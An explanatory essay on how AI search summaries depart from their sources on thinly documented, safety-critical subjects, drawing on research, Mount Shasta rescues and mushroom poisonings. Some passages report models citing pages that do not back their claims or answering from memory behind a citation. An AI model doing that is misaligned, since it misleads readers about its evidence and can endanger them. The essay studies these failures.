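# How AI summaries depart from their sources on thinly documented, safety-critical subjects

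## What a faithful summary is, and why thinly documented subjects are a hard case

Many search engines now answer a question with a few paragraphs of prose above the list of links, and chatbots give the prose alone. A large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more of it, writes those paragraphs. When it writes from documents that a search has just supplied, the result is a *grounded summary*. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google's AI Overviews are grounded summaries, and chatbots with web search also produce them.

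The source documents are meant to constrain what the model writes and let the reader check it, but this only partly works. A summary can still include statements found in none of its documents, or omit a warning found in all of them. On a familiar subject, the reader may notice the error, or the next search result may contradict it. Errors are harder to catch on subjects such as mountain routes, wild food and rare diseases, where few documents exist and a mistake can injure someone.

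An invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. Suppose a walking club looks after a little-visited mountain called Skarn Fell (neither exists) and posts this notice:

> Skarn Fell, north route. Turn round by noon, wherever you are. The gully below the summit is safe to cross only when frozen. Carry three litres of water per person.

A walker asks a chatbot whether the north route on Skarn Fell is all right this weekend and what to bring.

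### From the question to the cited answer

The system first turns the question into search queries. Google's guide for website owners calls its version "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds, for example, also leads to searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Extra queries can find pages that the original wording would have missed, but they can also stray from the question. If "Skarn Fell gully" becomes "how to cross a snow gully", the search returns sound general advice but misses the notice. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an average faithfulness score of 0.645 for systems that broke the question into parts, against 0.778 for systems that kept it whole, and suggests that queries with many parts make the search less focused.

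The search may match words, or it may compare *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers, one per text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Embedding search copes well with synonyms, but it can miss a relevant page that is in the index. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *With Argus Eyes*. They took subjects with a Wikipedia page, used the opening paragraphs of related pages as queries, and mixed each target with 799 unrelated entries. Contriever, a standard embedding model, ranked the target in the top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. People don't usually search with encyclopaedia paragraphs, so this figure doesn't predict how often a real search engine would succeed. The more useful finding is that the searches found some entries reliably and missed others with almost every query.

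Systems also cut long pages into passages, usually before anyone searches, and the cut can separate a statement from its subject. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a typical pipeline and collected its failures. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the pipeline missed the passage containing the answer, which said only "the country" because the name was in another passage. Cutting the Skarn Fell notice after its first line would likewise separate the safety advice about a gully from the name of the mountain.

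Next, a second model usually re-orders the passages and passes only the top few to the model that writes the answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' court cases, a passage reporting that one defendant got eight years in prison reached this step but ranked below the cut-off. The answer then said that the other defendant, who got four years, had the longer sentence.

When the model then writes its answer, it can misread a passage, conflate two passages, or fill a gap from memory. It can also treat missing information as evidence that nothing happened. In one example, the model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages contained nothing about fundraising that month, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

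Finally, a summary's citations may not show where its statements came from. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can answer from memory, then look through the retrieved passages and cite one that fits. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original date had answered from memory. Six small open models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, and the four larger ones attached citations to 89% to 100% of those remembered claims. The rate of answering from memory depends on how implausible the planted date is (for one model it rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the dates became less plausible), so no single figure deserves much weight. The more reliable finding is that the models were about as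 likely to cite a passage for a remembered claim as for one taken from the passages.

Leung and colleagues examined 377 wrong answers by hand to find the earliest step that had failed in each. That step was search in 161 cases, writing in 93, splitting in 77 and the choice of passages in 46, so three quarters of the failures began before the writing step. They had not tuned their pipeline heavily, and better splitting together with more passages raised its share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

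### Three tests that can disagree

A summary written from the wrong passages may still follow those passages perfectly, so describing it requires separate terms for three tests. *Faithfulness* is whether the documents behind a summary support every statement in it, true or not. *Accuracy* is whether the statements are true of the world, regardless of the documents. *Citation support* is whether the page linked to a statement backs that statement. The popular word "hallucination" doesn't distinguish between these tests. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies it to content that is false, contradictory, or made up without a reliable basis. A summary that correctly repeats a false page fits this definition only because its content is false.

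| Case | On Skarn Fell | Faithful? | Accurate? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but false | A rockfall last month made the gully unsafe in any season, and the summary repeats the old notice | Yes | No | Yes |
| True but unsupported | The summary adds that the gully faces north-east. It does, but no retrieved page mentions it | No | Yes | No |
| Supported by a page other than the one cited | The noon rule comes from the notice, but the link leads to a hotel's page about the fell | Yes | Yes | No |

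*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case like the one in the last row. An AI research agent took figures that were available in other documents and cited only an OECD report, which does not support them. A second agent then copied both the figures and the citation into the finished report. Comparing the report with the first agent's notes would not have revealed the error, because the two matched exactly.

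*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement so far, put 11,200 questions from expert forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they linked to. A judge model (a language model that decides whether a page supports a claim) classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting their page. That is a failure rate for citation support rather than faithfulness. A sentence taken correctly from one retrieved page but linked to another would count as a failure, so the share of unfaithful sentences could be a good deal lower.

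In the same audit, 27.1% of the cited pages were an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog used for a medical question. This failure had little connection with misrepresenting sources. GPT-5 cited unsuitable pages only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of what it cited, while a Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable pages 30.1% of the time and misrepresented 12.3%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but whatever the model, an official-looking link is poor evidence that the sentence beside it is faithful.

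### Five ways to get the notice wrong

To score a summary, researchers usually split it into *claims*, which are single checkable statements. The Skarn Fell notice contains three claims, about the turn-round time, the state of the gully, and the water. A faithful summary might read: "Turn back by noon. Cross the gully only if it is frozen. Take three litres of water each." Each version below contains one fault.

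| Fault | Faulty summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Turn back by noon. Cross the gully only if it is free of ice. Take three litres of water each. | The advice about ice points the opposite way |
| Dropped condition | Turn back by noon. The gully is safe to cross. Take three litres of water each. | "Only when frozen" has gone |
| Strengthening | Turn back by noon. Once frozen, the gully is completely safe. Take three litres of water each. | A minimum condition has become a guarantee |
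| Added claim | Turn back by noon. Cross the gully only if it is frozen, as it usually is until April. Take three litres of water each. | Nothing in the notice mentions April |
| Omission | Cross the gully only if it is frozen. Take three litres of water each. | The noon limit is missing |

A model can reverse a source's meaning while citing a real and relevant document. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal reports in Chinese, includes a report on an appeal over a family's property arrangement. According to the report, the court had treated the arrangement as a gift contract. That phrase appears in the judgment as the label of the dispute and as one party's argument, but the court did not hold that the arrangement was a gift contract.

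Dropping a condition and strengthening a claim can overlap. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) counts a lost qualifier as strengthening, along with changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all". On dangerous subjects, it is still useful to treat dropped conditions separately, because a checker can look for a missing season, dose or patient group. Mohammadi also has a strict and useful rule that added claims count as departures from the source even when they are true. The added claim that the gully stays frozen until April may well be true, but the walker can't tell that it, unlike the sentences around it, did not come from the club.

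Omission is the odd one out, because every sentence in the faulty version is faithful. A checker who takes the summary claim by claim and looks each one up in the notice will find nothing wrong, and the walker will still be on the mountain at three in the afternoon. (Some automatic scores work in exactly this way.)

Nobody has settled how common subtle faults are compared with outright invention. Seo and colleagues built their scale to catch lost qualifiers and reversals, but found that most citing sentences had either full support or none. Leung and colleagues' automatic labels for 832 wrong answers instead show more misreadings of a passage (178) than fabrications (34). Part of this conflict is only apparent, because "no support in the cited page" includes sentences that came from some other page. The automatic labels also matched human judgement on the type of error only 40.3% of the time,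 too rarely to settle the question.

### What "thinly documented" could change

A subject is *thinly documented* when few reliable texts on it exist, so a model's training data and a search engine's results both contain little reliable information about it. Researchers first studied the shortage in training data, under the name "long-tail knowledge". Most facts appear rarely on the web, although a few appear all over it.

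In the classic study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each quiz question, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were some ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To test whether rare questions were simply harder, they also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, which points to the documents themselves as the cause. Abbas and colleagues summarize a 2023 finding by Mallen and colleagues as showing that memory is enough for popular subjects but not for rare ones.

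Those models are long obsolete, but the unevenness remains. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) had GPT-5 Mini answer questions from memory, then with search. From memory, it scored 73.7% on Wikipedia subjects and 25.0% on patents. Search raised those scores by 7 and 33 percentage points, respectively. *Think Before You Link* (2026), which studied how models work out which person or thing a name refers to, also found that retrieval helped far more with rare names than with common ones.

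Search helps most where the model's memory is weakest, so the simplest prediction, that thin documentation defeats retrieval, looks wrong as it stands. But in Cho and Lee's test the collection always contained the answer, and on a thinly documented subject it may not. Four features of such subjects could each cause problems, and they are described below as hypotheses to test against real cases.

The plainest feature of a thinly documented subject is that few pages describe it. If ten sites describe a route, search can miss nine and still succeed, but if only the club's notice exists, search fails when it misses that page. The model's memory of the subject will also be poor, for the reasons Kandpal and colleagues gave. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that people catch errors on common subjects because sources repeat and confirm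 one another, and that rare subjects lack this safeguard. One finding from Cho and Lee counts against the retrieval part of the hypothesis. Only 1.4% of facts in their Wikipedia collection occurred in a second passage, yet search did better there than anywhere else, so a page is not hard to find merely because it is the only one.

Often a single authority holds the facts, such as a park office, a local mycological society or a specialist clinic. Its page may be missing from the search index, or its owner may have withdrawn it from use in AI answers. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announces a test of a setting that lets sites stop their content from being used to ground those answers. Without the authority's page, a summary has to rely on blogs and copies. Copies can also mislead the reader, because five pages that repeat one old notice look like five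 independent sources, even though a model trained on all five has learned from only one. However, a reader who knows which authority holds the facts also knows where to check the summary.

Local and seasonal facts go out of date while the page stays the same. A search may return last winter's notice, a model's memory stops at the date its training ended, and a summary in the present tense hides the age of both. On Skarn Fell, even a current notice that says "only when frozen" doesn't establish whether the gully is frozen on Saturday. A good summary would include the condition and refer the walker to a conditions report. The temptation to drop the condition may be that doing so answers the question more directly.

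Rare names can also be confused with similar, more common ones. A search for Skarn Fell could easily return pages about Scafell, a much-climbed English mountain. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes how this can happen. Embeddings keep the general kind of thing, such as "a place", but blur which one, so the search returns plausible but wrong results. Cho and Lee's figures are consistent with this. With their largest search model, the top ten passages held everything needed for 89% of questions on Wikipedia, where passages differ widely, but only 63% on patents and 41% on the US legal code, where passages resemble each other most. (They tested four collections, which also differed in other ways.) *RPDR* (2026) notes that models relying on memory also tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones. A reader who does not know the name well will not notice the mistake.

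Thin documentation might help in one respect, although the argument so far assumes that it hurts. A model with no stored information about Skarn Fell can't add remembered details to its summary, and a short notice is easier to summarise than a long report. Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text did best on the rarest questions, perhaps because the articles were shorter and the facts simpler.

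Whether models benefit in the same way depends on what they do when their training covered little about a subject. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about invented, rare and common terms, and recorded how often they declined to answer. Refusal rates for invented terms had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare terms, against 0.322 with those for common terms, so a model's handling of a made-up name is a fair guide to its handling of an obscure one. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline when a term does not exist, probably because the search finds nothing. They worry more about rare terms that return a few matches. Skarn Fell is in this position, with enough text to start an answer and perhaps too little to finish it.

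## Mountain rescues after trips planned with chatbots

The walker on Skarn Fell has real counterparts. On Monday 31 August 2026, rangers and volunteers helped three novice climbers down from Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California. The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for their route and packing list. Nobody has published the conversation, so although the rescue is good evidence of how climbers get into trouble, it is poor evidence of whether Gemini's answer was faithful to any source.

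### Sixteen hours to the summit

FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the fullest timeline, based on a US Forest Service press release. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) adds details from the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office. The men left the Clear Creek trailhead on Saturday 29 August, reached the springs above it at about 8 p.m. and camped at 8,400 feet. They set out for the summit at 3 a.m. on Sunday with daypacks and food and water for an eight-hour climb.

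By 1 p.m., after ten hours, they had reached only 11,000 feet. The sheriff's office advises anyone who has not summited by noon to turn round, so that enough daylight remains for the descent. The three debated turning back and kept going. Two hours later they rested at Mushroom Rock, at about 12,800 feet, where one group of climbers advised them to go down and another encouraged them to continue. (At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because they imply a climb of 1,800 feet in two hours after ten hours on the previous 2,600.) The three reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours past the turnaround time.

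About an hour into the descent they phoned for directions. The phone they were navigating with died, and in the dark they strayed into Mud Creek Canyon, a steep glacial canyon beside the route. One man, who had kept his headlamp packed to save its battery, fell and injured his knee. Around midnight they stopped at about 11,000 feet, without enough warm layers or an emergency shelter. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning. Strong winds ruled out a helicopter, so the men walked down and got to the trailhead at about 6:30 p.m.

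According to the sheriff's office, Gemini had advised the men to bring "far less food and water than their group required". *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that the men also told rangers Gemini had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats take too long to digest. Officials have released little else about what Gemini wrote.

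### What the rangers had already published

Mount Shasta is well documented. Forest Service climbing rangers run the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center, which has a page on each main route, dated reports from rangers who have just climbed the mountain, and an advisory they update through the season.

Parts of the men's plan matched this guidance. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's route page, *Clear Creek*, describes the route as the easiest way up and tells most people to allow two or three days, and the men allowed two. *05-04-26 General Conditions & Climbing Information* (2026), by lead climbing ranger Nick Meyers, recommends starting between 2 and 5 a.m., and they started at 3. But it also recommends turning round between noon and 1 p.m. and carrying a bivouac sack, an emergency bag for a night in the open.

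| Point | Reported about Gemini's advice or the men's plan | Forest Service guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water | "Far less" than they needed; no amounts published | Bring extra of both; no amounts given |
| Kind of food | Simple carbohydrates rather than fats | Not covered |
| Time | Eight hours up; accounts differ on where the figure came from | 8–10 hours up for most people in good condition, 4–5 hours down |
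| Turnaround | No report of whether Gemini mentioned one | Noon to 1 p.m. |
| Gear for a night out | No report of Gemini's advice; the men had at least one headlamp but no emergency shelter or adequate warm layers | Bivouac sack, extra clothing, headlamp |

The eight-hour figure may have been reasonable, even though the climb took sixteen. The range in the table comes from the U.S. Forest Service's *So you want to climb Mt. Shasta* (2015), a handout for novices, and applies to a climb of just over 7,000 feet. The men had about 5,800 feet to climb from their camp. At the handout's pace, that takes between six and a half and eight and a quarter hours, or somewhat longer if thin air slows the upper part. An answer of "eight hours" could therefore have been faithful to an official source, but it would still have left out the condition about fitness, and food for eight hours of climbing would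 not have covered the descent.

Food and water are harder to check, because even a well-documented mountain can have few records on the exact point a climber asks about. The handout, the route page and Meyers's advisory contain no quantities, only the advice to bring extra. A ranger's July report, also titled *Clear Creek* (2022), adds that the only water on the route is at the springs, near where the men camped. They had to carry everything they would drink above that point, but no ranger had recorded how many litres that meant. A chatbot asked for a number would have had to take it from general hiking pages or fall back on *gap-filling*, which means answering from the model's memory when its documents do not cover the question.

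The official texts also appear to conflict. One advisory from the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center recommends Clear Creek as the best choice for beginners and for late-season climbs. Meyers's May advisory includes a standing warning that unguided novices should avoid the north and east sides, and Clear Creek is on the east side. The warning also mentions glacier travel, so it probably refers to other routes, but faithful AI summaries of the two texts could still lead to opposite conclusions about whether Clear Creek suited these three men.

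Other ranger guidance describes the hazard that caught them. MacArthur (2025), in *10-03-25 General Conditions & Climbing Information*, called Clear Creek "safe and enjoyable, IF you stay on the route", with dangerous terrain on both sides. Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *Clear Creek Route via CC Trailhead* (2020) describes climbers who missed the trail at the springs in poor visibility and went down into Mud Creek Canyon. A summary that kept only "safe and enjoyable" would have omitted the most important condition, staying on the route.

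A faithful summary of the wrong page would not have helped either. The route description on SummitPost, a website written by climbers, is detailed and sensible. It gives the time required as "a long day" and the difficulty as "walk-up", but includes no turnaround time. An answer based on that page alone could be entirely accurate and still omit the rule under which the men would have turned back at noon.

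### Several explanations and no transcript

Gemini may never have retrieved the rangers' pages. Checking this would require the search queries and the list of pages they returned, and neither is public. Nobody has reported whether Gemini searched the web for these answers.

Gemini may instead have found the right pages and misreported them, for instance by leaving out the turnaround time. Anyone who has both could check Gemini's answer against the pages in a few minutes.

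Gemini may instead have answered from its training data. The advice on carbohydrates is weak evidence of this, because none of the ranger guidance discusses carbohydrates. But Gemini could equally have found that advice on a page about sports nutrition.

There is better evidence that the men ignored good advice, although the advice known to have been good came from people. They kept going after debating whether to turn back at 1 p.m., and again after another party told them to go down. Whether Gemini had also given them a turnaround time is unknown. Meyers told Jefferson Public Radio that the AI's information "wasn't terrible" and that the men had "poor mountain sense". The sheriff's office called the reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep". Both judgements can be true, since a mostly sound plan can still include too little water.

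The men's question could also have been the problem. FOX Weather reports that they used AI to work out how much food and water they would need for an eight-hour climb. If they supplied the eight-hour figure themselves, Gemini may have given a fair answer to a question that left out the descent and any delay. Engadget's *PSA* instead reports that Gemini told them to prepare for eight hours. The sheriff's phrase, "their planned 8 hour ascent", is consistent with both accounts.

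The published accounts therefore show that the men ran short of supplies and disregarded some sound advice on the mountain. They don't show whether the chatbot's search failed, it misread a page, or it answered from memory, which matters for judging its faithfulness to sources. The packing advice is also less clearly inaccurate than it first appears, because the sheriff's office judged it partly by the needs of an unplanned night out. I would still fault any packing list for a 14,000-foot peak that didn't allow for one.

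### How the story grew in the retelling

Some of the coverage has the same faults as a bad summary. Gibson's *3 Climbers Rescued After Using AI To Help Summit Mount Shasta*, written for a local radio station, says Gemini gave "bad advice about everything", which is much stronger than anything the officials are quoted as saying. Complex's *Three Novice Hikers Rescued From Mount Shasta After Trusting AI* describes a 7 p.m. summit as five hours after noon, when it is seven.

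The OECD's AI incident monitor publishes machine-written summaries. One of them, *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), says the hikers received inadequate advice "on supplies and route". The sheriff's office criticised the advice on supplies, but said only that the men had used Gemini for information about the route. The summary added the claim that the route advice was bad, so anyone tallying AI navigation errors from such entries would count one that no official had described. The entries are useful for finding primary reports but are a poor substitute for them.

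### Other trips, with the same gap

Meyers dealt with two more visitors in 2026 whose plans involved AI. A woman who had camped in a prohibited area said ChatGPT had told her she could. A man was wandering around a trailhead with an AI-generated map. Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, a High Country News article, that the map had prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. The map is better evidence than anything from the rescue because a ranger could compare the chatbot's actual output with the terrain. The comparison shows that the map was inaccurate, but not whether the model had misread a good map, copied a bad one or made it up.

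In British Columbia, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on the back of Crown Mountain. News stories focused on his use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He later said he had also consulted Google Maps and AllTrails, a popular hiking app, so his choice of route can't be attributed to Claude alone. The Shasta climbers had also used YouTube and AllTrails. In May 2025, rescuers in the same province helped two hikers who had planned a trip up Unnecessary Mountain with ChatGPT and Google Maps and then encountered snow. They may have relied on a summer description of the route, or may never have asked about snow.

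A Peruvian trekking guide told the BBC in 2025 about meeting tourists who were planning to hike to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", a place in Peru that does not exist. The guide explained that the name combined two unrelated places. This case is unusual because the error can be identified without a transcript. It resembles the confusion of rare names described in the previous section, but it is unclear whether a model combined the names itself or repeated a page that had already done so.

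### What a useful incident record would contain

Rescue teams write reports to improve rescues, and have no particular reason to collect evidence about language models. A few additions would make their reports far more informative:

- **The whole conversation**, including the hikers' questions, the name of the model and whether it searched the web. On Shasta, this would show who came up with the eight hours.
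- **The pages that the search returned**, saved as they stood that day. Rangers revise their advisories, so a later comparison with the live page could blame the model for a change in conditions.
- **The other sources the group used**, and which decisions each one informed.
- **What the group carried**, in litres of water and quantities of food, beside what the chatbot recommended.
- **The warnings they received**, from the chatbot, signs or other people, and what they did about them.
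- **How the AI use came to light.** Hikers who volunteer it and hikers who answer a routine question produce very different counts.

Asking Gemini the same questions today would not recover the missing answer, because Google updates the model, the wording of an answer can vary between attempts, and a search for the route may now turn up news of the rescue. Reports of poisonings after AI advice also need a record of the original answer.

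### Whether AI has led to more rescues

The available counts show no surge in rescues so far. Peterson quotes the superintendent of Grand Teton National Park, in Wyoming, as saying that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Over the same period, rescues on Shasta stayed near their average of a dozen a year. Wyoming recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024.

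The Wyoming figures cover about ten months of 2026 but all of each earlier year. If calls came in evenly, 312 by late October would mean about 386 by the end of December, below 2025 but slightly above 2024. Calls are seasonal, so this is only a rough correction, but it suggests that 2025 was a high year and not that 2026 is an exceptionally low one.

The Grand Teton figure is too broad, because "travel information" covers questions about restaurants as well as hiking routes. Far fewer than 26% of visitors may have used AI to plan a hike. Still, the park has warned visitors that AI information may be out of date and can direct them to the wrong trail, according to Buckrail, a local news site.

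Mount Shasta has too few incidents for one year's count to reveal a moderate effect of AI planning on risk. The U.S. Forest Service's *Mount Shasta Wilderness Climbing Ranger Report* (2025) lists one search, nine rescues and two deaths among 5,000 to 6,000 attempts. With an average of 12 incidents a year, chance alone will produce yearly totals from about 5 to 19. If 26% of climbers planned with AI and this doubled their risk, the expected total would rise from 12 to about 15, well within that range. AI would have to more than triple its users' risk for the expected total to exceed the range.

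These counts are therefore good evidence against a large wave of AI-caused rescues, but they cannot rule out a serious increase in danger for the people who rely on chatbots. A direct comparison would require the number of climbers who planned with AI and came home safely, which nobody collects. The counts also cannot show whether the summaries were faithful to their sources, since either an accident or a safe trip can follow a faithful summary or an invented one.

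It is also unclear what these hikers would have done without a chatbot. Clear Creek was already dangerous before 2026, when Meyers first saw incidents involving AI. Both of the 2025 deaths happened there, and the Miami Herald (2025) reported that in August of that year sheriff's officials counted six calls for help on the route within two weeks. Searching the web for a route could go wrong too. KOBI, an Oregon television station, reported on three hikers who reached Shasta's summit at about 2:30 p.m., began to run out of daylight on the way down and Googled a faster route. One became separated from the others, and all three spent the night on the mountain. MyRCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) appears to describe the same rescue, which began near the Clear Creek trailhead two years before ChatGPT was released.

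## Wild mushrooms and plants: advice on what is safe to eat

In one foraging case, unlike in the mountain rescues, part of the chatbot's answer survives. In late 2024 Meta added a chatbot called FungiFriend to a Facebook group where 13,500 members discuss and identify mushrooms from the north-eastern United States. A member asked it how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*, the violet crown cup. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* reports that FungiFriend called the mushroom "edible but rare" and said that "cooking methods mentioned by some enthusiasts include sautéing in butter", adding it to soups or stews, and pickling. The species accumulates arsenic and has caused at least one documented death.

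The member had typed the species' correct name, so FungiFriend did not have to identify the mushroom. Its error was in what it wrote about the species, which makes this the foraging case closest to a bad summary.

### How "edible" and "toxic" can both be in print

According to *Is arsenic responsible for the toxicity of the Violet Crown Cup?*, from the Institute of Geology of the Czech Academy of Sciences, people once ate the violet crown cup and considered it edible until several poisonings in the early 20th century. Chemists have since measured arsenic at up to 0.9% of its dry weight, mostly in a less toxic form. The mushrooms also contained a highly toxic form, in amounts too small to pose an acute risk, but the amount rose when the researchers simulated digestion in the stomach. They could not establish that arsenic caused the poisonings. A summary that said "poisonous because of its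 arsenic" would therefore be safer than FungiFriend's answer but would still claim more than the researchers established.

Old books stay in print and online after opinion changes, so a model could have reached "edible" in several ways. It could have accurately repeated an outdated page. It could have dropped "formerly" from "formerly considered edible", which reverses the advice. Or it could have answered without consulting a source, after training on both outdated and current texts. Nobody has established which documents, if any, FungiFriend used. The phrase "mentioned by some enthusiasts" suggests sources but names none that the reader could look up.

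Other mushrooms besides the crown cup have changed status. Chemistry World's *Fatal toxins found in ‘edible’ wild mushrooms* reports that a species people thought safe may cause a deadly kidney disease already linked to one of its relatives. Findings like this make every existing guide that lists such a species as edible dangerous to follow.

Two other cases also look like failures of text. In 2023, Gizmodo journalists got Google's experimental AI search to produce a step-by-step recipe for *Amanita ocreata*, a deadly mushroom, according to *Mushrooming Risk*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2024). The recipe is unlikely to have come from an outdated cookbook. The model more probably applied general cooking instructions to the mushroom named in the question, although a screenshot of the answer isn't enough to confirm this.

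In the second case, from South Korea, Financial News' *Does it have anti-cancer effects?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had recommended a highly toxic species, which the newspaper's English edition calls the Red Reindeer Antler Mushroom. The country's National Institute of Forest Science warned that recipes for it were spreading rapidly. ChatGPT may have accurately repeated recipes that were already online, or it may equally have invented the advice, which people then passed on.

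### When the question is a photograph

Most foraging incidents start with a photograph, which the system has to match to a name before any text about the species becomes relevant. Faithfulness doesn't apply to this step because there is no source document. It applies only when the system describes the species it has named, and that description may be about the wrong mushroom even if it is completely faithful to its source.

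In an anecdote from Public Citizen's report, the edibility advice was right for the species named, but the identification was wrong. A forager photographed some mushrooms with Google Lens, an image-search tool, which identified them as *Macrolepiota procera*, the parasol mushroom, and rated them "Choice edible". The parasol is a prized edible, but the forager had found *Chlorophyllum molybdites*, a toxic lookalike nicknamed "the vomiter". A couple who ate a panful were seriously ill for hours.

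The case of ChatGPT and the poison hemlock belongs here too. A woman sent ChatGPT a photograph of a plant on her property, and it answered that she had carrot tops. It listed poison hemlock among the similar plants, but when she asked directly whether she was holding hemlock, it held to its answer on the ground that the picture showed no hollow stems with purple blotching. As IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* points out, the photograph showed exactly those features. ChatGPT had the right botanical test and misread the picture. (The article's opening says that the woman ate the plant. The rest of it describes a near miss, in which her friend, a YouTuber, checked the image with Google Lens and got the correct answer.)

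Claypool saw a similar error in a custom chatbot called GPT Mycology. Given a close-up of a deadly galerina, a small brown mushroom with the same type of toxin as the death cap, the chatbot described it as having gills "free from the stem" and no ring. The photograph showed attached gills and a faint ring. A beginner who trusted the description could have ruled out the galerina and concluded that the mushroom was the edible deer mushroom, which grows in the same places.

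Australian poison researchers measured how often such errors occur. They gave three identification apps photographs of 78 mushrooms that an expert had identified. The best app was right 49% of the time overall and 44% of the time on toxic species. The other two were right 35% of the time overall. On death caps, the three apps were right 67%, 60% and 27% of the time. In some cases the apps mistook toxic Australian species for similar edible ones from North America, much as models confuse rare names with common ones. The photographs date from 2020 and 2021, so the scores describe old software. The test also measured only identification, and a model could identify every species correctly but still misreport what its sources say about them.

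### A warning that did not prevent the meal

In June 2026 a Chinese user photographed mushrooms picked in a residential compound and asked Doubao, a chatbot from the company behind Douyin, what they were. Doubao named an edible species, the shaggy ink cap. After reports that the user had been poisoned, Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, said Doubao had also warned that the mushroom was very easy to confuse with a toxic one (the same "vomiter" as in the Google Lens case), that a photograph could not rule out toxic lookalikes, and that the user should not eat the mushrooms if they were wild (Luo [罗], 2026, *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”*).

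If Li's account is complete, the answer probably misidentified the mushroom but included a good warning, with the name of the specific lookalike and instructions for the user. But the account comes from the company with the most to lose, and Li did not say what the mushroom was or where in the answer the warning appeared. The position matters because a reader who sees the name of an edible species first may pay little attention to anything below it.

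Public Citizen recommends that companies constantly remind users that AI makes mistakes, and that apps never attach edibility ratings to identifications made from photographs. The Doubao case suggests that reminders alone will not be enough, but it can't show how often they fail, because news outlets don't report on people who read a warning and throw the mushrooms away.

An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China*, also adds an injury that Luo does not describe, stating that the Doubao user suffered acute kidney failure. *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026), an article in 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), gives that diagnosis for a different man, from the city of Zhuji, whose story comes just before the Doubao case. If the model that wrote the entry worked from an article like this one, it could easily have merged the two patients.

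That article has an AI-written summary at the top, which readers can compare with the text below. Li had advised people to treat AI answers as a reference and check them elsewhere, but the summary changes this to advice not to rely on AI to judge whether food is safe. It also attributes to Li the point about toxic lookalikes, which the article quotes from Doubao's answer. Both changes are harmless here and push the reader towards caution, but the first clearly strengthens Li's advice.

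### Which failure was it?

| Case | Failure | What would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| FungiFriend and the violet crown cup | Text about a named species | The documents it used, if any |
| Google's recipe for *Amanita ocreata* | Text about a named species | The pages behind the recipe |
| ChatGPT and the antler mushroom | Probably text about a named species | The full answer and its sources |
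| ChatGPT and the poison hemlock | Photograph | Little doubt about the type |
| Doubao and the shaggy ink cap | Probably photograph, then a warning not followed | The whole answer, and the true species |
| A family in Wuhan | Photograph, but the wording is unclear | Whether the AI named a species or gave a warning |
| The man in Zhuji | Cannot be placed | What he submitted, and the whole answer |

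The Zhuji man had picked mushrooms near his home, and an unnamed AI told him they were non-toxic. He spent time in intensive care with kidney failure and muscle breakdown before recovering. It is unclear whether he sent the AI a photograph, a description or a name, so it may have misidentified the mushrooms or misreported the facts about them.

人民日报健康客户端 (People's Daily Health), in *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026), reports that parents in Wuhan with years of foraging experience photographed their mushrooms for an AI to check as an extra precaution, and ate them after it gave no indication that they were poisonous. An AI makes a false claim if it says a poisonous mushroom is safe and omits a warning if it only names the species, but the family may have taken either as reassurance. The article's headline says a four-year-old girl was admitted to intensive care, while its text says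 it was a nine-year-old boy.

### Why edibility resists a short answer

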